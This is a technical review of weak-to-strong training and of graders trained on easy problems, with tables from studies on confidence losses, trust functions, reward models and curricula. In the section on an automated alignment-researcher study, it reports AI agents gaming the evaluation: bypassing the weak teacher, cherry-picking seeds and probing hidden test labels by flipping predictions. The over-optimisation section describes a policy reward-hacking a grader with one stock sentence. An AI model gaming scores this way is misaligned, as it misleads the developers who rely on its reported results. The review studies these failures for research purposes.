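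When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had seen no example more than once, so it can't have been memorising them and was probably learning the teacher's pattern of mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping when the student's accuracy peaked would have given a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Finding the peak in accuracy requires true labels, so a developer who has a few hard examples with reliable answers could use some of them to find it.

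Burns and colleagues also tried several remedies for noisy labels, including generalised cross-entropy and stronger regularisation, and found no significant improvement. On reward modelling, fine-tuning the student first on the text of the chatbot replies, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

### Letting the student overrule the teacher

The most successful change on the language datasets was an auxiliary confidence loss:

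$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", and $f_w$ is the teacher's. The hard label $\hat f$ is the student's own answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The loss equals the cross-entropy with a single soft label, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$, so its gradient on the "yes" logit is $f$ minus this soft label. A positive gradient makes "yes" less likely after a training step.

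In these three invented cases, the true answer is yes, $\alpha$ is 0.75, and the student's answer counts as yes above 50%.

| Student | Teacher | Mixed label | Gradient from teacher's label alone | Gradient from mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.18 |

When the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher is wrong, the teacher's label alone would pull the student strongly towards "no". With the mixed label, the student hardly moves, and at 0.6 it becomes more confident in the right answer. In the last case, the student is unsure and leans the wrong way, and the loss strengthens its mistake even though the teacher is right. The method therefore works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

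The value of $\alpha$ starts at 0 so that the student has time to learn the task from the teacher. It rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off between yes and no shifts so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch count as yes. This matches the datasets, which had equal numbers of each answer, but makes the method hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers.

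With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because those students had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

### Training only on examples easy for the teacher

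Burns and colleagues also tested whether the student would do better without the examples its teacher found hard. They kept only the 5–20% of weak labels in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70–80% were.

To separate difficulty from label errors, they then trained on true labels only. They rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model, and kept the number of training examples the same at every difficulty cutoff. Even with correct labels, leaving out harder examples generally lowered accuracy, though large models trained on easy examples still often did well. Small models got worse when the training examples were too hard for them, much as in Yadav and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning.

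The chess results were less encouraging. The researchers trained models on Lichess puzzles with Elo ratings below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models generally improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the zero-shot baseline, and sometimes slightly worse.

### How neighbouring examples correct wrong labels

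Training rewards a student for agreeing with its teacher, so it isn't obvious why the student should do better than the teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how it can, using a crude teacher as an example. The teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the two words appear equally often.

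Suppose the rule wrongly labels the review "An incredible waste of two hours" positive, but correctly labels its paraphrase "A horrible waste of two hours" negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't match both labels. If there are ten such paraphrases and eight are labelled correctly, the student fits the labels best by answering "negative" to all ten, because that contradicts two labels rather than eight. In doing so, it corrects the two wrong labels. It will probably also answer correctly on "Two hours I'll never get back", which has no label but means much the same. Lang and colleagues call the first effect pseudolabel correction and the second coverage expansion.

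They prove a bound for each true class. Leaving out a term for reviews whose paraphrases get different answers from the student, it is

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with teacher} \;+\; a\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $a$ is the teacher's error rate on that class. The number $c$ is higher when groups of correctly labelled reviews have many wrongly labelled neighbours. Without the $c$ term, the bound would only express the obvious fact that the student can be wrong where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong.

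To test the theory, the researchers trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They computed the limits below from a tighter version of the bound. The student's errors are the worst of five runs.

| True class | Teacher's error | $c$ | Upper limit from the theory | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
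| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of its teacher's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, which is consistent with the bound. On reviews that the rule hadn't labelled, the student's error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The theory assumes that the teacher is right more than half the time on each class, that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that only counts words can violate the last condition, because it can match every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

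Hard problems may not meet the second condition, because a systematic error can also affect a problem's nearest neighbours. The student can then correct the error only by using what it learned in pretraining.

### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels. Their theorem covers tasks where the model predicts a number $y$. If the teacher predicts $t$ and the student $s$, then

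$$\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(t-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-t)^2.$$

The last term is the misfit. The theorem requires that the student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if training adjusts only a final linear layer. It must also contain the true function, and the student must be the function in the set closest to the teacher. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the true function then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

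In an invented example, two questions have true answers 1 and 2. The student can only answer $a$ to the first and $2a$ to the second, and it chooses the $a$ that best fits its teacher's answers. The example has three teachers, all with the same mean squared error.

| Teacher's answers | Teacher's error | Fitted $a$ | Student's answers | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
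| 3 and 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 2.5 |

Suppose the true answers are 1 and 2. If the teacher answers 3 and 1, the student can't reproduce any of the error, so it learns the true answers. If the teacher instead doubles everything and answers 2 and 4, the student can represent the doubling, so it copies the teacher exactly and is no more accurate.

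In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, the student's gain over its teacher was close to the misfit. But misfit is a good sign only when the student has the better internal representation of the data. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in simulations, the student did worse than its teacher, and the misfit matched the accuracy lost. The formula, which estimates the student's error as the teacher's error minus the misfit, can also be too optimistic. On one molecular dataset, it gave an error of 0.90 for the best of eight students, whose actual error was 1.07, though it still ranked that student first.

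Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removed the need for a convex set. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) show that the student's performance also depends on how accurate and well calibrated its teacher is, and that training too long on weak labels harms it.

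### Mistakes the student can predict

Burns and colleagues confirmed that students copy predictable errors. They added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", so that the student could reproduce the weak labels by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

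They also compared different kinds of label error at the same error rate, using linear probes on science questions. When they designed the setup so that the student could reproduce the teacher's predictions, the student hardly improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Language models are probably better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including common misconceptions. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, but that may not hold when the teacher is a person. Results with model teachers could therefore be too optimistic.

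Pretraining data could also inflate the results, because the GPT-4 models had probably seen questions and answers similar to those in the language datasets. But the students in the AlexNet experiment had seen no image labels during pretraining, and they still recovered about half of the gap.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues select the weak labels more carefully and leave the student's training unchanged. When the teacher answers a question, they record its internal state at the last token. A small network, which they call a trust function, uses this state to predict whether the answer is right. They train the network on questions with known answers, use it to score the teacher's answers to new questions, and keep the answers with the highest scores.

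The table shows some of the results. "Random" means the same number of weak labels chosen at random instead of by the trust function, although for mathematics the random choice was balanced by difficulty. The true-label students also trained on the same number of examples.

| Test | Teacher | Student | Before training | Random | Trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
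| AIME mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Choosing weak labels with the trust function made a large difference on general knowledge, but on mathematics, randomly chosen weak labels already gave most of the improvement. On chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted weak labels than with true ones, mainly because the trust function picked more useful puzzles. With true labels on those same puzzles, the student scored 43.6%.

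The trust function's preference for easy puzzles doesn't explain the result for the 14-billion-parameter student, because randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. Those random puzzles did help the smaller 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students.

A developer can use a small audited sample to decide how many labels to keep. If $n$ of the audited labels score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

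$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 audited labels and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the developer can guarantee an error rate below 10% only if fewer than 4.5% of the audited labels are wrong. The guarantee weakens if the developer tries many thresholds and picks the best. In one test with a 10% limit on the error rate, this rule kept 16% of the weak labels.

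Trust functions need some true labels for questions in the same format, and they work less well when the format changes. For the mathematics test, the network trained on MATH problems and then scored answers to harder ones. This is close to the situation of a developer who has true labels only up to a certain difficulty. Only 69% of the answers the network kept were right, compared with 95–98% on general knowledge and chess.

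### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train on weak labels (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Burns and colleagues had recovered the smallest share of the performance gap on this kind of task.

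Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results for five days, or 800 hours across all nine. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, also reports that on new tasks the best method had a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

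Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs on the chat task from 0.62 to 0.93, so the one that reached 0.97 is apparently not among them. All five change how much the student relies on each weak label:

| Method | PGR | What it does to the labels and data |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Trains mostly on examples where the weak label agrees with a probe of the student's internal state, then adjusts the student without labels |
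| EM posterior | 0.78 | Replaces each weak label with a probability that combines it with the student's own opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's more confident half, then on everything at a lower learning rate |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Relabels the data with copies of the student, then softens the labels that the student learns least from |

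The highest-scoring of these starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and looks for a direction in the student's internal state that gives consistent answers. After a short round of training on the reweighted examples, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers confident and consistent. An answer scores 0.8 if the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being the better one in either order, but only 0.16 if it gives 90% to whichever reply comes first. The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way.

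The EM posterior method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student thinks A is 80% likely to be better, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the new label gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%.$$

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's probability falls to 31%. The student then trains on the new labels. The method uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and the cycle repeats once. The method is a version of the transition matrix that varies from example to example and adds information from the student.

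In practice, overlap density resembles Lang and colleagues' theory. It favours examples whose nearest neighbours, as measured with the student model, have the same weak label, so it would also keep a group of neighbouring examples that all have the same wrong label.

Some of the agents' solutions didn't use the weak labels at all. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified this shortcut and another that involved running the code in the coding task to see whether it worked. The most common answer is also unreliable for problems that most solvers get wrong, which are the ones a developer needs help with.

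The agents could request PGR scores without limit, so the test questions partly served as training data for the search. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the true labels of individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the PGR of 0.97.

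Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it was the EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method relies on the student's initial preferences between replies, which were weak in Sonnet 4's base model when it was asked to pick A or B. The researchers suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would have helped, but they didn't try it.

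A developer can't calculate PGR on problems without known answers, so they have to choose a method on easier problems and hope it still works on the hard ones. The mixed results on code and Sonnet 4 show that it may not. The developer should use a few audited hard problems to check that the student beats both its teacher and its own zero-shot score before using the method on the rest.

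## Scoring hard problems with a grader trained on easy ones

Weak-to-strong training still needs a label for every hard question. A developer can avoid hard labels altogether by training a grader on easy problems and using it to score attempts at hard ones:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on solutions to easy problems.
2. Have the generator attempt easy problems, and label its answers or steps as right or wrong.
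3. Train a second model, called a reward model or grader, to predict those labels.
4. Have the generator attempt each hard question many times, and score the attempts with the grader.
5. Use the scores to choose an answer, which researchers call re-ranking, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### When checking is easier than solving

The method works only if the grader generalises to hard problems better than the generator does. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of mazes. A model trained to solve small mazes may fail on larger ones, whereas the ability to check a path carries over more easily. Checking means looking for a wall at each move, which works in a maze of any size. Similarly, anyone can check the two factors of $2^{67} - 1$ with one multiplication, but finding them takes a long search.

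Language models are somewhat better at checking solutions than at writing them, even on very hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions and compared their judgements with human annotations. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. The two shares would have been equal for a model that approved every step, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

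Checking an answer is no easier than solving the problem when the grader has no working to check. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, asked GPT-5.4 to judge answers to geometry problems without seeing the solutions, so it effectively had to solve each problem itself. About a fifth of the answers it confidently rejected were correct.

A grader may also lack the knowledge to follow a hard solution. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checking accuracy levelled off on difficult problems, and using a stronger checker didn't help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, reports that general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8.

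The grader and the generator may make the same mistakes. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a grader that starts from the same model as the generator may be most overconfident about the responses that are easiest for the generator to produce. Adding more graders doesn't necessarily solve this. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

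### Outcome, process and combined graders

An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. A program can easily label the training data by comparing each answer with the known one, but it will also label as correct any solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning can be very common on hard problems. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check 195 geometry solutions with correct answers, and it accepted the reasoning in only 12. It may have been too strict in some cases, since about 12% of its rejections concerned details that the text of the problem didn't settle. A human reviewer agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked.

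A process reward model instead gives each step a probability of being correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe the usual training objective. If the first wrong step is number $j$, and the grader gives step $t$ a probability $r_t$ of being correct, training maximises

$$\log(1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t.$$

The steps after the first mistake don't count, because it is often unclear what would make them correct.

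Step labels can come from people, as in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, or from an automatic method such as Math-Shepherd. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that Math-Shepherd has a model continue a partial solution several times, then scores the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. The method can't label steps in problems without known answers. It can also give a wrong step a high score if the model usually recovers from it.

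Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, combined the two kinds by training one grader on both step labels and final-answer labels. (They are a different team from the one behind *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*.) They tested 7-billion-parameter graders on equal numbers of right and wrong examples, so guessing would score 50%:

| Grader | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final answers |
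|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

### Best-of-n and weighted voting

With several attempts at a question, the simplest way to choose an answer is majority voting, which takes the most common one and needs no grader. Best-of-$n$ takes the answer from the attempt with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores $s_i$ of all the attempts that give the same answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total:

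$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} s_i.$$

A process reward model produces one score per step, so the developer has to combine them. Sun and colleagues found that taking the lowest step score worked well for best-of-$n$, and multiplying the step scores worked well for weighted voting.

One of their test problems concerns a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway. Its speed is 400 metres an hour, so the hallway is 10 metres long. A solver who muddles the units may divide 90 by 2.5 and answer 36. Here are five invented attempts:

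| Attempt | Answer | Step scores | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Majority voting chooses 36 by three votes to two. Best-of-five also chooses 36, because the grader scored attempt 1 highest despite its mistake. In the weighted vote, 36 gets 0.65 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.78 and 10, the correct answer, wins with 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95. Weighted voting can choose correctly despite a single bad score because it also counts the other attempts.

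On one Level 5 MATH problem in Sun and colleagues' experiment, 139 attempts gave the wrong answer, 36, and 99 gave the right answer, 10. The grader had trained only on levels 1 to 3, but its scores totalled 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting chose 10. Sun and colleagues selected this problem as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often weighted voting picks the right answer when the most common answer is wrong.

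### Fine-tuning and re-ranking results

Sun and colleagues treated levels 1–3 of MATH as easy and levels 4–5 as hard, and used only the questions, not the solutions, from the hard levels. They used Llemma 7B and 34B, mathematics models from 2023, and ran the experiments with two sets of training solutions. GPT-4 wrote the first, which comes from PRM800K and has human step labels. ChatGPT wrote the second, called MetaMath, whose step labels come from Math-Shepherd.

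They first measured how well the generators did without a grader. The test contained 500 problems from all five levels.

| Generator | Solutions | One answer: all levels | One answer: easy only | Majority of 256: all levels | Majority of 256: easy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| 7B | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| 34B | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
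| 34B | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% | 45.6% | 43.4% |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. On the hard test problems alone, the 7B model did slightly better without those solutions, scoring 12.2% instead of 9.9% with PRM800K and 14.9% instead of 13.7% with MetaMath. These differences amount to only six and three problems, but they fit the earlier evidence that small models learn little from problems that are too hard for them.

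Re-ranking helped more, with accuracy reaching 52.5% using a 34B generator, a 34B grader and 1,024 attempts per problem, although both models had trained only on easy problems. Majority voting over 256 attempts had given 46.0% with the PRM800K solutions. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard levels, and it also beat best-of-$n$. Even a 7B grader improved the answers of a 34B generator. The graders generalised best on algebra and precalculus, and worst on counting and probability.

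The combined grader beat the other two kinds when the step labels were the human ones from PRM800K, but adding outcome labels made little difference when the step labels came from Math-Shepherd. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because Math-Shepherd's step labels are already based on final answers.

They repeated the experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, using Code Llama models and outcome reward models trained only on introductory problems. The table shows how many problems the 34B model solved completely:

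| Method | Introductory (100) | Interview (300) | Competition (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, trained on all levels | 22 | 15 | 2 |
| One program, trained on easy problems | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Best of 16, trained on easy problems | 30 | 32 | 3 |
| At least one correct program in 16 | 44 | 55 | 8 |

The grader nearly doubled the number of interview problems solved, but it still missed many correct programs. The competition results are too small to support a conclusion.

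### What reinforcement learning added

Sun and colleagues also used the process reward models to train the 7B generator, mainly with a form of reinforcement learning called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The reward came only from the grader on hard questions, but on easy questions it could also include whether the final answer was right. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions.

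| Solutions | Training | Easy test problems | Hard test problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Fine-tuning only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy questions, no grader | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, with grader | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath | Fine-tuning only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath | PPO, easy questions, no grader | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
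| MetaMath | DPO, easy questions, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath | DPO, all questions, with grader | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, with grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

In their published abstract, Sun and colleagues highlight the 34.0%, which was better than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the gain from PPO with the grader over fine-tuning alone came from easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. With PRM800K, PPO solved 48 more problems than fine-tuning alone, 41 of them easy and 7 hard. With MetaMath, it solved 26 more, 23 of them easy and 3 hard.

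The grader accounts for only part of these small gains on hard problems. PPO on easy questions with known answers, without any grader, produced five of the seven extra hard solutions with PRM800K and one of the three with MetaMath. Adding the grader and the hard questions therefore gained two hard problems in each case. DPO with the grader matched the best hard score, 16.0%, without training on any hard questions, and adding them reduced its score to 10.7%. An accuracy near 15% on 262 problems has a margin of error of about four points, so only the drop to 10.7% is likely to be more than chance.

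The reinforcement learning experiments also used some labels for hard problems. Sun and colleagues used accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide when to stop training and which saved version of the model to keep. A developer with no hard labels would have to validate on easy problems, and could keep training after accuracy on hard ones had started to fall.

The experiments therefore give much stronger support for re-ranking than for reinforcement learning. The grader helped choose among 1,024 attempts, but training the model with it barely improved the model's single answers to hard problems.

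### Over-optimisation

Training against a grader can make a model worse because it rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including the grader's mistakes. The same happens when a developer selects from too many attempts. Suppose 1% of the attempts at a hard problem are correct and score 0.90, and 0.5% contain a flaw that the grader mistakes for excellent reasoning and score 0.95. All the rest score lower. Best-of-$n$ gives the right answer if the sample contains a correct attempt and none of the 0.95 ones, which has probability $0.995^n - 0.985^n$:

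| Attempts | Chance of choosing a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 14% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Up to about 100 attempts, a larger sample helps by making a correct attempt more likely. Beyond that, it mostly raises the chance of including a flawed attempt that the grader scores highly. Sun and colleagues suspect that this kind of over-optimisation is why best-of-$n$ did worse than weighted voting. In the invented example, weighted voting would still work with 1,000 attempts if the flawed ones gave many different answers.

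Reinforcement learning searches much harder for such flaws, because each update makes the successful ones more common. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They tried two widely available graders:

| Grader | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
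| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Never above 4% |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen grader, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The grader checks for wrong steps, and that sentence contains none. With the Skywork grader, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions, and its average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the increase came from style.

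Larger reward models delay the decline in true performance but don't prevent it, according to a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Tiwari and colleagues cite. General language models can be just as easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, wrongly accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the original model, as Sun and colleagues did with PPO, and stop training early. Choosing when to stop requires a few reliable answers to hard problems.

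Gadetsky and colleagues found that a grader trained without labels was harder for the generator to exploit than one trained on human step labels, though the generator still exploited it sometimes. They had a language model judge several solutions together, then trained the grader to match the probabilities the model assigned to marking each step right or wrong. The grader was up to 15 points more accurate at finding the first wrong step than the same model judging solutions one at a time, with the largest gains on the hardest datasets. In principle, a developer could train such a grader directly on hard problems, but it would probably inherit any mistakes the language model makes consistently.

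### Tests on problems harder than the grader's training data

Yue and Qu directly tested how much worse a grader does when it is trained only on easier problems. They counted a geometry problem as hard if its reference solution had at least four steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 184 hard problems 16 times each, and outcome graders based on the same model scored the attempts.

| Method | Accuracy on hard problems |
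|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.9% |
| Weighted vote, grader trained on problems with one to three steps | 46.2% |
| Weighted vote, grader also trained on hard problems | 53.4% |
| At least one correct answer in 16 | 79.3% |

The grader trained on easier problems helped, but it delivered only 31% of the improvement from the one that had also seen hard problems. It still helped on hard problems, where its gain of 3.3 points was close to its gain of 3.6 points on easier ones. The comparison is weakened by having only one training run for the easy-trained grader, and by the other grader having more training data as well as harder data. However, three runs of the other grader all scored between 52.7% and 53.8%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the seven-point gap between the two graders.

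Correct answers to hard problems are often rare, which makes grading harder. Yue and Qu tested another 441 problems, most of which a specialised geometry program had failed to solve, and grouped the results by how many of the 16 attempts at each problem were correct. The grader had trained on both easy and hard problems.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
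| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

Weighted voting works better when several attempts reach the correct answer. Best-of-$n$ works better when only one or two do, though neither method is reliable then. Increasing the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of weighted voting stayed at about 38%.

A grader does more damage if it discards attempts before they are finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained generators and graders on levels 1–4 of MATH and tested them on Level 5. After each step, the grader ranked the partial solutions, and the generator continued only the highest-ranked ones. The researchers compared how often this search produced at least one correct solution with how often sampling the same number of complete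 solutions did.

| Grader | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |
| Process | +5.0 points | −39.1 points |

The grader helped slightly with one finished solution, but with 32 it had discarded so many good partial solutions that plain sampling did far better. The losses were 23.9 and 37.8 points even when training included Level 5, so most of the problem came from relying too heavily on the grader, not from the jump in difficulty. Relying on it less, by choosing partial solutions partly at random, made the outcome-based grader's selections up to 11 points more likely to include one that could lead to the correct answer.

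### What a grader can pass on

A grader can apply standards learned on easy problems to hard ones when both require them, such as converting units or using a formula correctly. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, a Level 4 problem asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times the exterior angle. The most common answer, given in 132 attempts, was 0, and the highlighted solution with this answer misused the formula for the sum of the angles. The grader gave those 132 attempts a total score of 0.03, and gave the 94 attempts with the correct answer, 15, a total of 17.3.

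A grader can't choose or reward a solution that the generator never produces. On about 31% of Yue and Qu's 441 problems, none of the 16 attempts was correct, so no grader could have helped without more attempts or a better generator. Where correct attempts are rare, reinforcement learning can make them more common if the grader recognises them.

A grader also can't reliably judge a step that depends on knowledge it lacks. If it was trained on school problems, it might detect an arithmetic mistake in a research proof on random processes. But unless it learned the stochastic sewing lemma in pretraining, it can't tell whether the proof's version of the lemma is correct or invented. The grader may also reproduce systematic errors in its training labels.

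## Raising the difficulty in stages

When a model can't yet solve the problems that matter, the developer can train it on problems slightly above its current level and raise the difficulty as it improves. In reinforcement learning, the developer needs a reference answer or a grader at every level. In self-training, the model's own answers become the labels for the next level, so the developer needs correct labels only at the start.

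### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so if all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight is useful, meaning that it contains both successes and failures, with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Pass rate | Useful groups |
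|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At low pass rates, this probability is roughly the group size times the pass rate. According to *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stalls when that product is far below 1 on most problems. Larger groups raise the probability only in proportion to their size. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

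Many ordinary training problems are too hard for small models. *POPE* reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used mathematics set, even with 32 attempts at each.

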